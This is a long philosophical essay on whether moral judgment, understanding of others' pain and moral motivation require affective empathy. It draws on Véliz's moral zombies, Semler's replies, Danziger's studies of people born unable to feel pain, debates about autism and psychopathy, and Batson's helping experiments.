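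The philosopher R. M. Hare said that someone who calls an act "wrong", meaning only that other people call it wrong, is using the word in inverted commas. A prisoner who has heard many sermons and sat through several trials could learn to use moral words this way very well.

In familiar cases, it hardly matters that a man only reports what others condemn, if his answers are right. But he will be wrong whenever they are wrong. In a slave-owning society, he would have described slavery as acceptable and had no way to discover his mistake. He would also have nothing to report on a question so new that nobody had formed an opinion. Isern-Mas and Gomila are right about this much when they discuss their robot. However, people who feel nothing for the victims can also reason from a principle, for instance that nobody may treat a person as property, and so may reject what everyone around them accepts.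 Empathy did not stop many slave owners, who had normal feelings but kept them for their own families.

Participants in the tasks also give their verdicts on paper, and these can differ from what they would decide to do. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) reports that, among 102 French students, psychopathic traits were related to what the students said they would do but not to what they called acceptable. This fits Cima's conclusion rather well, though the students were only imagining a choice.

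### The budget

Suppose the city official has £600,000 and three groups of applicants. Forty people sleeping rough need a bed for the winter, at £10,000 each. Three hundred housebound old people need a weekly visitor, at £1,000 each, and two hundred young children need speech therapy, at £1,500 each. Meeting every need would cost £1 million.

If she wants to help as many people as possible, she should pay for all the visits and therapy, which uses up the money and helps 500 people. If she thinks the worst off come first, she should pay for the 40 beds and spend the remaining £200,000 on visits, which helps 240. The second plan gains 40 beds but gives up 100 visits and 200 courses of therapy. If visits and therapy do each person about the same amount of good, the beds are the better use of the money only if one bed does more good than visits or therapy for seven and a half people, or if she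 gives extra weight to the worst off.

Very little of this requires shared feeling. The costs can be worked out with arithmetic. Whether the worst off should come first is a question of principle, and the best-known way to think about it is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which a person considers which rules she would choose if she didn't know which position in society would be hers. That takes imagination and self-interest, but no empathy. Prinz similarly argues that he can find a tax policy unfair after considering how it affects various people, without imagining any of them suffering, because a policy is unfair when it hands out benefits without proper regard to what people deserve.

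Hume gives less support than one might expect to the view that moral judgment needs empathy. He observes that single acts of justice often go against humane feeling, as when a judge makes a poor man pay a debt to a rich one, and that only the whole system of rules benefits society. Hume still traces our approval of the system to sympathy with the public, but he doesn't want judges to decide each case by how sorry they feel for the parties. An official who followed her sympathies might easily favor children because she has children herself.

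So affective empathy isn't necessary in principle for this decision, because an official without it could reach as good a division as anyone else. People don't seem to need it at the moment of deciding either, though the official may have needed it at the age of four, if Hoffman and Passos-Ferreira are right. A machine with no feelings could also reach as good a division. Prinz would deny that the machine had judged anything to be fair, but each claimant would receive the same amount.

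She could still go wrong in judging whether a winter bed does more good than seven and a half weekly visits. To judge that, she has to know what a January night on the pavement is like for the people who spend it there, and what it's like to go a week without speaking to anyone. She can consult death rates and hospital admissions, and she can ask the claimants, but she also has to understand the answers.

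## Recognising and understanding suffering one cannot feel

The official can at least compare a January night on the pavement with nights when she was cold or frightened herself. An agent that has never felt anything has nothing to compare it with, so on Torrance's Organic view it never truly understands anyone's experience.

Understanding suffering takes at least two kinds of knowledge, and an agent might have one without the other. It might know *that* pain is bad, and that this counts against causing it, but have little idea *how bad* a particular pain is. Philosophers have argued mostly about the first kind, but a doctor deciding on a dose mostly needs the second.

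### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences at all. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such creatures could be moral agents. They would give to charity and protect vulnerable people, and some of them would insult and betray others, all without any pleasure, guilt or pain. She thinks algorithms already resemble them in a few respects, because they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail and feel nothing about it. Her argument against both goes roughly like this:

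1. A moral agent must be autonomous, in the sense of governing itself, and answerable to others for what it does.
2. It can be neither unless it responds to moral reasons.
3. Often the moral reason against an act is that it would hurt someone. To respond to that reason, an agent must understand what it is to inflict pain.
4. To understand what it is to inflict pain, an agent must have experienced pain.
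5. Algorithms and moral zombies have never experienced pain, or anything else.
6. So they don't respond to moral reasons, and they are not moral agents.

Véliz's argument depends mainly on the premise that understanding requires experience. She illustrates it with a woman who asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie steps off, but it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason. A robot might also offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but Véliz thinks it would only be following an instruction, because it has no idea how aching arms feel.

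Véliz thinks a general sense of what pain and pleasure are like is enough experience. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can feel for a woman in labour and want to relieve her pain. Without that general sense, an agent's "values" would only be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

The woman's foot is free whether a human being or a moral zombie responds. A moral zombie by definition does whatever a human being would do, so imagining one can't show us a situation where a lack of sentience leads to the wrong act. (Philosophers who think zombies are impossible will say that anything that behaved so well would have to feel.) Véliz is mainly concerned with who counts as a moral agent, and she has a practical reason, which is that if people start to blame algorithms for the harm they do, those who design and use them may escape the blame.

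But Véliz also claims that no agent will identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them without sentience, which is a bolder claim than any Wallach and his co-authors made. The philosopher James Moor distinguished *explicit ethical agents*, which identify ethical problems and work out solutions for themselves, from *full ethical agents*, which also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. In her view, the two categories are really one. She imagines a programmer who wants a machine to avoid causing suffering, and so instructs it not to make people cry. The machine will then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but he will never think of every exception, and the machine will still be tracking tears when it should be tracking suffering.

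This is a serious problem for crude rules, but it's not obvious that feeling would solve it. A nurse who winces whenever a child cries is very good at detecting distress, but she also winces at vaccinations. She gives the injection because she learned from medicine that measles is worse. A machine that treated crying only as evidence of suffering, and weighed that suffering against the disease, could reach the same decision. In reply to a similar argument, *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) points out that if nobody can reduce ethics to a set of rules, the difficulty is in how to program machines, whether or not they are conscious.

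### The blind woman's concept of red

Raffaele Rodogno argued in 2016 that an agent needs moral emotions even to grasp what "morally wrong" means. He is a neo-sentimentalist; roughly, he explains wrongness by the emotions that wrong acts merit, such as guilt and anger. On his view, someone can use the concept correctly only after learning when those emotions are warranted.

Rodogno compares moral concepts to colours. As Semler describes the analogy, a blind woman has a device that identifies the frequency of the light coming from anything she touches. She can sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones and draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people draw. But she can't grasp how colours connect with moods, because that depends on how the colours look. Rodogno thinks an agent with no moral emotions would similarly miss part of what makes an act wrong.

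Semler gives three answers. First, the blind woman has the concept of red even if she can't make some inferences about it, and an agent can likewise have the concept of wrongness without being able to make every inference about it. Second, she can learn how colours are connected with moods. People can tell her that blue is calming, and she might guess for herself that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. Third, whether a system without consciousness would misuse the word "wrong" may be an open empirical question, which philosophers shouldn't settle in advance.

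The answer about having the concept is convincing, but the one about learning the connections understates the difficulty. If someone mixes a new shade of green, a sighted person can look at it and say whether she finds it restful, while the blind woman has to ask somebody or extrapolate from other greens. An agent without moral emotions may be at the same disadvantage with a new kind of practical joke that most people would immediately recognise as humiliating. Semler accepts that people without feelings might struggle to notice moral situations in time to act. That makes moral emotions very useful, but an agent without them could still notice the humiliation by other means.

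### What an agent can learn about pain

Semler's main reply to Véliz relies on a distinction between two aspects of the concept of pain. The *first-person* aspect is knowing what pain feels like. The *third-person* aspect is what people apply to others, as when a man sees his neighbour limping and thinks "he's in pain" without feeling any pain himself. An agent could have the whole third-person aspect without the first-person one. It would know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this would be enough for the agent to know and fulfil its obligations.

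The agent would also have several ways to find out when somebody is in pain. It could recognise the signs, hear about it from the sufferer or a third person, apply a definition, or look for the brain activity that accompanies pain. People use some of these methods too, and Semler holds that it matters whether an agent gets the information, not how.

Noticing that an action would injure someone is different from treating the injury as a reason against it. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would hurt nobody. He might notice that the bystander would be injured but attach no importance to it, or he might think injuries very important but be bad at spotting them, perhaps because he finds faces hard to read. Semler argues that an agent without consciousness could do both well, since it could believe that the short way would injure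 someone and count that belief against taking it.

Véliz would still say that such an agent doesn't understand why the injury matters. To test for understanding, Semler borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Suppose a nurse has to remove a dressing that has stuck to a wound. It would be wrong to rip it off, because that would hurt the patient and soaking it first takes only two minutes. According to Hills's list, someone who understands why it would be wrong can do six things:

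1. Follow the explanation when another person gives it.
2. Give the explanation in her own words.
3. Work out that ripping the dressing off is wrong, from the facts about the pain and the two minutes.
4. Draw the right conclusion in a similar case, for example that it's wrong to wake a patient at 3 a.m. for a blood test that could wait until breakfast.
5. Supply the right explanation when told only that ripping the dressing off is wrong.
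6. Supply the right explanation in the similar case, when told only that waking the patient is wrong.

The similar cases test whether someone has merely memorised an answer. None of the six abilities is described in terms of feeling, and Semler sees no reason why an agent without consciousness should lack any of them. One might object that this makes understanding too intellectual. Semler discusses the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, who thinks that emotional experience gives people a fuller grasp of what makes an act wrong, but also allows that people can reach moral understanding in more than one way.

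The example is easy because soaking the dressing takes only two minutes. If it took an hour, and three other patients were waiting for the same nurse, she would need to know how much ripping it off would hurt to draw the right conclusion. The list tests whether someone can reason from facts about pain, and in hard cases one of those facts is how bad the pain is.

### Is a little experience enough, or necessary?

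Véliz requires only some basic acquaintance with pain, which Semler calls a "kernel" of experience. Semler objects that this kernel seems to contribute little. Someone who has been sad now and then doesn't understand depression as a result, and a depressed friend would be right to resent being told otherwise. People can also see that it may be wrong to harm octopuses, even though no one can imagine what an octopus feels.

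These examples show that a little experience isn't enough to understand someone else's suffering, but they don't show that experience is unnecessary. Everyone in them has felt pain, and Véliz can say that this is how they know an octopus's pain would matter. Semler acknowledges this gap and says the possibility of moral understanding without any consciousness is somewhat speculative, since no such agent exists. But Semler thinks those who believe experience is necessary must now explain what it adds.

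Having felt pain might give an agent one more reason to believe that pain is bad. An agent that has never felt it can only point out that people who have felt it say it is bad and will give up a great deal to avoid it. Someone who has felt pain can also cite her own experience. She is better placed to know, as an eyewitness is, but other people can learn from what an eyewitness tells them.

Véliz's argument therefore seems to depend on an ambiguity in the phrase "understand what it is to inflict pain". If it means knowing what the victim's pain feels like, only a being that has felt something similar can understand it, but we have no argument that an agent needs this knowledge to treat the pain as a reason. If it means grasping why the pain counts against the act, an agent does need that understanding, but can apparently get it from what others say. Neither reading makes both premises clearly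 true. The argument may still show that there is something a moral zombie doesn't know, but it doesn't show that the zombie can't know that pain is bad and act accordingly.

Knowing how bad a pain is may be more difficult. Semler quotes the philosopher Lidal Dror on whether people who aren't oppressed can understand the harm done to people who are. Dror writes that what really matters is "that (and perhaps how much) someone was hurt", and that exactly how the hurt feels is less important. Including "perhaps how much" is a large concession, because someone who has never been hurt in that way may find it hard to judge how much it hurts.

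### People who have never felt bodily pain

Experiments with people who have congenital insensitivity to pain can provide some evidence on whether people can recognise and understand suffering they cannot feel. Nagasako (2003) describes pain as having sensory, affective and evaluative components. The sensory component includes where the pain is and what it's like, the affective component makes it unpleasant and creates an urge to escape it, and the evaluative component concerns how the person interprets it. Insensitivity to pain covers a range of deficits in these components.

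The neurologist Nicolas Danziger, who works at a pain centre in Paris, and his colleagues tested how such patients perceive other people's pain. The results are in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). The patients and a control group did three main tasks:

| What they had to go on | How the patients' judgements compared with the controls' |
|---|---|
| A verbal description of a painful situation | No difference |
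| A facial expression | Very similar |
| A video of an injury, with no visible or audible reaction from the person | Significantly lower, and more variable |

The patients also felt less unpleasant emotion when they watched the videos. They knew as well as anyone that injuries such as burns are painful, something people can learn from conversation. They could also read pain in a face. But they had trouble when they saw only the injury and had to work out how much it hurt.

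Patients who scored higher for emotional empathy (much the same as affective empathy) gave higher pain ratings for both the faces and the injuries. In the control group, empathy and pain ratings were unrelated. Danziger's team concluded that people don't necessarily need a normal experience of pain to perceive or empathise with other people's pain, but that those who lack this experience may greatly underestimate pain when emotional cues are missing, unless they are empathetic enough to compensate.

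This suggests that ordinary people can judge an injury from their own past injuries, so how empathetic they are makes little difference. Patients with no such memories need another method, and affective empathy seems to help. But a correlation can't show which is the cause and which is the effect. A patient may describe himself as empathetic because he has always taken other people's injuries seriously.

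### What their brains do

Three years later, Danziger and two colleagues studied these patients' brain activity. Many researchers had thought that people understand each other's pain through *resonance*, in which the sight of an injury activates the observer's own pain system, so that he simulates what the other person is going through. Cognition and Culture's *Is resonance the cement of society?* describes how resonance was also supposed to make sympathy and morality possible. If the theory was right, the pain systems of people who had never felt pain should have been much less active when they saw an injury.

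*The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) describes an experiment in which thirteen patients who cannot feel pain and thirteen controls watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain while in a scanner. In both groups the videos activated the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two regions that researchers associate with pain. Danziger says in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine* that his team had expected "a huge difference" but saw the opposite.

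His team argues that these regions weren't simulating pain and may instead respond to the emotional significance of what a person sees. The regions are also active in grief and social exclusion, which the patients had presumably experienced and may have drawn on to make sense of physical pain. Krishnan et al., in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, found that even people who do feel pain have distinct brain responses to their own pain and to someone else's. They quote Adam Smith, who wrote that when our brother is on the rack, only imagination can give us any idea of what he feels.

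The two groups in Danziger's experiment did differ in other ways. Among the controls, more activity in the insula and mid-cingulate cortex went with more physical arousal, but among the patients it didn't. As in the earlier study, empathy scores mattered only among the patients. Those with higher scores had more activity in regions along the midline of the brain that people use to take another person's perspective. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, adds that the questionnaire measured affective empathy, and that the regions were partly different for injuries and for faces. Danziger told Science News that for these patients empathy is "far from automatic". Because the study had only thirteen patients, the true correlations could easily be larger or smaller.

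In *What Is It like to Feel Another's Pain?*, de Vignemont and Jacob propose a theory that fits these findings quite well. They distinguish *contagious* pain, in which an observer imagines the sensory side of someone's pain, from *empathetic* pain, in which the observer imagines its unpleasantness. A patient who has never felt a burn may be unable to imagine the sensation, but still knows what it is for something to be horrible. *Pain suffering and the self* describes a similar finding about people born without a limb. When they see that part of someone else's body injured, brain regions involved in emotional empathy become active, and they seem to understand the pain by inference.

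### How far the patients resemble a machine

Danziger's patients could still suffer. One woman with the condition had injured herself many times as a child without feeling anything. *Tension-type headache as the unique pain experience of a patient* (2009) reports that at 32, shortly after her brother's sudden death, she had a headache, the only physical pain of her life. Others develop pain from damaged nerves. Wheeler, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Case Report*, describe a woman whose nerve pain began after she fractured her pelvis, and discuss what the word "pain" means when someone like her uses it.

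These patients know fear and grief, so Véliz could say that they do so well because they have the basic acquaintance with suffering that she requires. Semler could say that they show how much people can learn about a pain they have never felt. The experiments can't show which interpretation is right.

The findings from Danziger's patients do count against the stricter view that nobody can understand bodily pain without having felt it. They also raise a problem for Véliz's suggestion that a general sense of pain and pleasure is enough. All the patients presumably had that sense, but some judged injuries to be much less painful than other people did. Véliz cites research in which people with psychopathy who tolerated more pain also tended to be more callous, and suggests that insensitivity to one's own pain may contribute to insensitivity to other people's. It doesn't always do so, because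 some of Danziger's patients scored high for empathy.

Unlike the patients, a machine with no feelings has no grief or fear from which to imagine how a burn feels. But it could have far more information than any patient, including what thousands of people have said about their own burns.

### The patient who cannot speak

Suppose a 78-year-old man had an operation on a broken hip yesterday. A stroke some years ago left him unable to speak, write or nod reliably. His doctor has to choose between a smaller and a larger dose of morphine. If she gives him too little, he may spend the night in agony, and if she gives him too much, he may become confused or stop breathing properly. She already knows that pain is bad, but she needs to find out how much of it he has.

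The hospital's protocol for hip operations sets a standard starting dose. It is based on what earlier patients said about their pain, so anyone can follow it, whatever pain they have felt themselves. But it is designed for the typical patient, and this man may not be one.

The doctor can also look at his face. According to *Emotional mimicry signals pain empathy as evidenced by facial electromyography*, people in pain typically lower their brows, raise their cheeks, tighten or close their eyes, wrinkle their noses and raise their upper lips. A trained observer, or in principle a camera, can score each of these movements. Recognising pain this way doesn't seem to require any experience of bodily pain, since Danziger's patients interpreted painful expressions about as well as the controls did.

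Faces can mislead, however. The stroke may have paralysed half of his face, and some people lie very still when they are in pain. *Pain Sensitivity and Observer Perception of Pain* notes that facial movements strongly influence how much pain people attribute to infants, children and adults with cognitive impairments. Observers' beliefs also affect what they see. Many people believe that autistic children feel less pain, and this may bias how they interpret such a child's behaviour. A machine trained to read faces from those people's ratings would learn the same bias.

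The doctor may learn more from the man's daughter than from the protocol or the camera. The daughter might say that he goes quiet and grips the sheet when something hurts, or that he told her before the stroke that he hated being drowsy and would rather put up with some pain. The doctor could also give him the smaller dose and see whether he relaxes. If he stops gripping the sheet, the doctor has learned something about his pain by experiment, without having to imagine it.

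The difficult case is when all these sources fail. The man has no family, his face doesn't move, and he lies in the same position whatever dose he gets. The doctor knows only what happened to his hip. Her task is then close to the one in which Danziger's patients gave low and inconsistent ratings, and one would expect a doctor who has broken a bone herself to have an advantage.

She probably does have one, but it may be small. In *Comment peut-on comprendre une douleur que l’on a jamais éprouvée ?*, a report in the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, Danziger says that we are all more or less insensitive to other people's pain, especially when there is no expression or visible injury. Her own experience can also mislead her. Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety scanned people while they thought about patients who felt no pain during surgical procedures but did feel pain at a soft touch.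 When a procedure would have hurt the observers but didn't hurt the patient, the observers used brain regions involved in telling oneself apart from others and controlling one's own responses, apparently because they had to set their own reaction aside. A doctor who asks only how she would feel with a broken hip may misjudge a patient whose nerves work differently from hers.

A machine would have to replace her imagination with other people's reports. Suppose thirty in every hundred patients who can speak report severe pain on the smaller dose. Suppose the larger dose would relieve all thirty, but would also cause two extra cases of dangerously slow breathing per hundred patients. The larger dose is then worth giving only if sparing fifteen people a night of severe pain matters more than preventing one case of slow breathing. The machine can find out whether it does without feeling either,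 by using the answers of people who have been through both, as a doctor who has been through neither would have to do.

These figures come from patients who could speak and may not hold for those who can't. Some may have damage to the brain regions that process pain, and others may suffer more because they can't ask what is happening to them. Because no one can ask them, neither the machine nor the doctor can be sure the dose is right. The most either can do is assume that whatever hurts other people also hurts the patient, until there is evidence that it doesn't.

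In principle, therefore, an agent can choose the dose without affective empathy or any experience of pain, so long as it has enough reliable information from people who have felt pain. Danziger's results suggest that, for people who have never felt pain, affective empathy makes a considerable difference when the patient shows no sign of it, and this may be partly because it makes them try harder. Danziger says that a doctor treating people with chronic pain, whose faces and bodies may show nothing, has to make an effort of imagination and abstraction, because otherwise it is easy to deny that they are in pain. He adds that this denial is terrible for the patient but much more comfortable for the observer.

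## Being moved to do what is right

A doctor may know how much pain her patient is in, judge that he needs more morphine, and still leave it to the night shift. She also needs a motive to act on her judgement. Shared feeling is an obvious candidate, because if the patient's pain troubles her too, she has her own motive for ending it. But Immanuel Kant described a man who loses that motive and helps anyway.

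### The philanthropist who stops feeling

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a philanthropist who has always enjoyed making people happy, until grief takes away all his sympathy for others. He can still help them, but their troubles no longer move him because he is absorbed in his own. He helps anyway, solely because it is his duty, and Kant says that his action has genuine moral worth for the first time. Hildebrand, in *Compassionate and Cognitively Diverse*, discusses a companion case, a man who is cold by temperament. He is indifferent to other people's suffering, but he understands that their well-being matters and does them great kindnesses.

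*Moral worth* is the credit an action earns through its motive, and an action can be right without it. The philanthropist's earlier gifts were right, and Kant thought such kindness deserved praise, but the gifts depended on his mood. Sympathy can also lead to wrong acts, as when a man feels so sorry for a friend that he helps her cheat in an exam. Someone who acts from duty does the right thing because it is right, so it is no accident that he does it.

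One can reject this account of moral worth and still accept that a man without sympathy could be moved to help. Kant stipulates this in his example and doesn't try to prove it. The philanthropist also had years of practice at helping before he went numb, so his case is little evidence about people who never had any sympathy. The man with the cold temperament is a better test, if such men exist.

Kant was less confident that duty alone would move ordinary people. Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, quotes a passage from Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals* which says that we have an indirect duty to cultivate our compassionate feelings, and so should not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons to spare ourselves pain. Nature gave us these feelings, Kant writes, to do "what the representation of duty alone might not accomplish". This comes close to saying that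 sympathy isn't necessary in principle, but that human beings shouldn't try to do without it.

Bollard has another reason for thinking that duty needs affective empathy. She cites the Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman, who says that moral principle alone can't make anyone sensitive to need. A philanthropist who doesn't notice a beggar won't help him, however strong his sense of duty. But this is a problem of recognition, and people can find out about need in other ways, such as by asking the parish for a list of people who need help.

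Kant also thought that a being could do right without any struggle. A "holy will", such as God's, wills what is right of its own accord. Dineen (2018), in *Kant, emotion and autism*, quotes Kant's remark that "ought" is out of place there. "Ought" applies to people because they are needy and easily tempted. So in Kant's view sympathy is at most a help to creatures who find morality difficult.

### From judging to acting

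Hume would say that Kant has left out desire. Hume held that reason can show people how to get what they want but can't make them want anything, so the numb philanthropist must still have a desire, if only to do his duty. Even if Hume is right, it doesn't follow that the philanthropist needs empathy, because wanting to do one's duty is not the same as feeling what somebody else feels. Driver (2010), in *Caring and Empathy*, agrees with Hume that our basic desires don't come from reason, but still thinks an agent can be moral without catching anyone's emotions.

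Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgement is motivated to act on it, a view called *motivational internalism*. If they are right, an agent that can judge without empathy can also be motivated without it, at least to some degree. In 2003 Adina Roskies argued against internalism, citing patients with damage to the ventromedial part of the frontal lobes, low down behind the forehead. She claimed that these patients keep their moral beliefs but lose all motivation to act on them.

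According to Miller's review of *Moral Psychology, Volume 3*, Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that Roskies relied mainly on a single patient, known as EVR, who had reasoned only about what other people should do. They added that he may have had trouble making decisions of any kind. Roskies answered that a loss of moral motivation still counts as one when it is part of a wider impairment, which seems fair. But such a wide impairment makes EVR poor evidence about empathy. Even if he did stop caring about right and wrong, we can't tell whether losing empathy alone would have had that effect.

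### Kennett's comparison

Kennett had already proposed a comparison that might do better. Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, sets people with psychopathy beside autistic people who speak fluently and have no intellectual disability. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People with psychopathy are amoral, and the usual explanation is that they lack empathy.
2. Autistic people lack empathy too.
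3. Autistic people are not amoral, and many of them are highly conscientious.
4. So a lack of empathy doesn't explain why people with psychopathy are amoral.
5. What autistic people have and people with psychopathy lack is "reverence for reason". They can see that other people's interests give them reasons to act, just as their own interests do, and they feel bound by those reasons.
6. So moral agency depends on reverence for reason, and empathy isn't necessary for it.

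Two of Kennett's examples, which Bollard examines closely, come from well-known autistic people. Temple Grandin built up a mental library of scenes of how people behave, and replays them like videotapes to work out what somebody is likely to do. Jim Sinclair was once with a man who was sobbing too hard to answer questions. Sinclair could tell that the man was upset and that doing something would be better than doing nothing, but didn't know what to do, and eventually realised that the man needed someone to touch him. Kennett thinks Sinclair was moved by a concern to do the right thing, whatever that turned out to be.

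Bollard points out that Sinclair could have had at least three motives. One is duty, as Kennett says. Another is a wish to do what people normally do when someone cries, since many autistic people put great effort into passing for normal. Or the man's tears may have affected Sinclair, who then wanted to comfort him. Only duty would give the action moral worth in Kant's sense, and nothing in the story shows that duty was Sinclair's motive. Michael Slote, who thinks that approval consists of empathy, had made a similar complaint. According to Driver, he thought Kennett's examples had more to do with fitting in or pleasing people than with morality.

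This suspicion is a little unfair to autistic people, because it applies to everyone. Few of us could say which of the three motives led us to put an arm round a crying colleague. But Bollard is right that anecdotes can't establish a motive, and Kennett's conclusion depends on establishing one.

### Four claims that can't all be true

Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith restated the puzzle as four claims, each of which has some appeal:

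- Empathy is the only source of morality.
- People who have no empathy should have no morality.
- Autistic people show a lack of empathy.
- Autistic people show a sense of morality.

Kennett and Victoria McGeer both give up the claim that empathy is the only source of moral motivation, but McGeer replaces empathy with another kind of feeling. As Miller summarises her chapter, autistic people have a strong need for order, which helps them manage a confusing environment, so they look for the principles behind whatever rules they find and want everyone to follow them. In McGeer's view, they respect reason because it serves something they care about, which makes them closer to Hume's picture of a moral agent than to Kant's. She speculates that people have three "spheres" of concern: compassion for others, concern with social position and structure, and concern with their place in some larger,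 "cosmic" order. On her account, people's moral characters differ according to which concerns are strongest, and in people with psychopathy not all three seem to be active.

Kennett replied that McGeer's cosmic concern might just be the Kantian disposition to act in ways one can make sense of. Heidi Maibom doubted that cosmic concern had much to do with moral action, and thought that concern with social structure explained the love of order well enough. An orderly system can also be unjust. A clerk with a passion for order might keep immaculate records of evictions that should never have taken place. If autistic people were moved by order alone, we would expect them to be as loyal to an unjust rule that kept order as to a fair one, but their own accounts of caring about other people suggest that they have other motives too.

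McGeer and Kennett agree that an agent can be moral without empathy, but they disagree about an agent with no feelings at all. On Kennett's argument, such an agent could be moral if it could respond to reasons. McGeer's argument rules this out because the agent would have no passion for order or for anything else.

De Vignemont and Frith question both claims about autistic people. They say that some autistic people may well be able to empathise, and they are unsure whether autistic people distinguish moral rules from conventions. In *Autism, Morality and Empathy*, they suggest asking whether a person takes an *egocentric* stance, which starts from oneself, or an *allocentric* one, which starts from others. They hope this will predict what an autistic sense of morality is like.

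The philosopher Elisa Aaltola goes further in defence of empathy. Dineen cites her 2014 work among the challenges to Kennett's conclusions. Aaltola argues that affective empathy, or resonating with how another person's experience feels, is the baseline of moral agency, and that reasoning and other capacities build on it. On her account, people with psychopathy lack this baseline and autistic people have it. If so, comparing the two groups supports the view that Kennett used the comparison to refute.

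### Whether autistic people lack empathy

Most of the evidence supports Aaltola here. Bollard describes an experiment by Isabel Dziobek and colleagues, who showed people photographs and asked what the person in each one was thinking or feeling. Autistic participants did significantly worse than the comparison group, but when the researchers told them the right answer, their emotional reactions were as strong as the comparison group's. In an earlier experiment by Marian Sigman and colleagues, parents playing with their children pretended to hit themselves with a toy hammer and showed distress. The autistic children were less likely to notice, but those who did reacted emotionally and comforted the parent as often as other children did. Sinclair describes the difficulty as "not understanding rather than not caring".

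The pattern is reversed in people with psychopathy. Bollard reports that 25 of them explained the behaviour of story characters as well as 25 matched controls did, which required working out what the characters had in mind. In other experiments, people with psychopathy had unusually weak bodily responses to distressed faces and voices.

To separate the effects of autism from those of alexithymia (trouble identifying one's own emotions), Brewer, Marsh and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia*, compared autistic and non-autistic participants with similar levels of alexithymia. They asked how acceptable it would be to make various emotive remarks to someone, and which emotion each remark would cause. Autism by itself did not predict the answers. Non-autistic people with more alexithymia judged differently from those with less, but alexithymia made no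 such difference among autistic people, who may not have been relying on emotional information. They seem to have reached the same judgments another way, but judging whether a remark is acceptable doesn't show that someone would be moved to act on that judgment.

Even the difficulty with understanding others may not be unique to autistic people. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argues that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other, and that psychologists have recorded only autistic people's side of this "double empathy problem". Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* cites studies in which autistic people got on better with one another than non-autistic people did with them. It adds that non-autistic people can usually get by without thinking about autistic people's needs, whereas autistic people have to think about everybody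 else's. The essay's "hunch" is that if poor understanding limits either group's moral agency, it limits both groups' agency in dealing with each other.

I wouldn't rest much on a hunch, but this one does point to something odd in the original puzzle. A teacher who can't see why a child is terrified of the school disco has failed at cognitive empathy, yet nobody concludes that the teacher is amoral. Dineen imagines such a child, Anne, an autistic girl who fears music and dancing and breaks the CD on the morning of the disco. Anne may be sorry that her classmates are upset without knowing why they are or what would cheer them up. In that case, she is moved by their distress but lacks the information she needs to respond to it.

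So Kennett's second step is false if "empathy" means affective empathy. Her argument then shows only that people can have trouble with *cognitive* empathy and still be thoroughly moral. Driver and Hildebrand face the same problem. Driver says that autistic people care about others although they don't seem to catch other people's emotions. Hildebrand recommends Kantian virtue partly because it includes autistic people, who he thinks would not meet Aristotle's requirement of having the right feelings. Both positions may be sound, but many autistic people don't illustrate them.

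Aaltola's conclusion doesn't follow either, because psychopathy dulls many other emotions along with affective empathy. Felletti concludes in *What Autism Can Tell Us* that autism studies don't help assess how affective empathy influences moral reasoning, and the same seems true of moral motivation.

### Refusing tainted money

Decisions that require people to give something up are better evidence of motivation than stories about comforting. Obeso, Moisa and colleagues (2018), in *A causal role for right temporo-parietal junction in signaling moral conflict*, devised a task in which people choose whether to give up money for a good cause, and whether to take money when a bad cause would benefit too. In 2021, Yang Hu and colleagues gave choices of this kind to autistic adults and a comparison group. The autistic participants were much more likely to turn down money when a bad cause would also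 benefit. The researchers suggest that these participants gave more weight to the harm the bad cause would do, and so applied a rule against serving it.

This result fits badly with the suspicion that autistic people only want to fit in, since the people they would have been trying to fit in with took the money more often. It doesn't show whether Kennett's explanation or McGeer's is right, because both a sense of duty and a love of order would make someone stick to a rule. It also doesn't show that anyone was moved without affective empathy, because the autistic participants probably had it. The result does suggest that firmness about a principle can move people when they can't see anyone suffering.

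### Elaine's electric shocks

Daniel Batson ran the best-known experiments on what moves people to help. He wanted to know whether people ever help for the other person's sake. *Why help others?* quotes an older, rival explanation from Charles Darwin, who thought that we relieve another's suffering so that "our own painful feelings may be at the same time relieved".

*Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* describes an experiment in which each participant, a woman, watched on a monitor as a young woman called Elaine appeared to receive uncomfortable electric shocks. The participants didn't know that Elaine was fictional. When Elaine seemed especially sensitive to the shocks, the experimenters asked the participant whether she would take them in Elaine's place. Half the women had learned that Elaine's values and interests were much like theirs, which Batson expected to arouse concern,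 and half that they were very different. Half could leave if they refused to take the shocks, while the others had to stay and watch.

If a woman mainly wants to end her own discomfort, walking out works as well as helping and hurts less, so she should help less when she can leave. If she wants Elaine to be all right, walking out achieves nothing, and the open door should make no difference. *The Development of Altruism with Special Reference to Human Relationships* gives the proportions who offered to take the shocks:

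| | Could leave | Had to stay and watch |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine was similar | 91% | 82% |
| Elaine was different | 18% | 64% |

When Elaine was similar to them, most women helped whether or not they could leave. When she was different, most helped only if they would otherwise have had to watch. Batson interprets this to mean that concern moved the women who felt close to Elaine, while personal distress moved many of the others. Affective empathy can turn into this kind of distress, and feeling bad at the sight of someone's pain moves people to leave as readily as to help.

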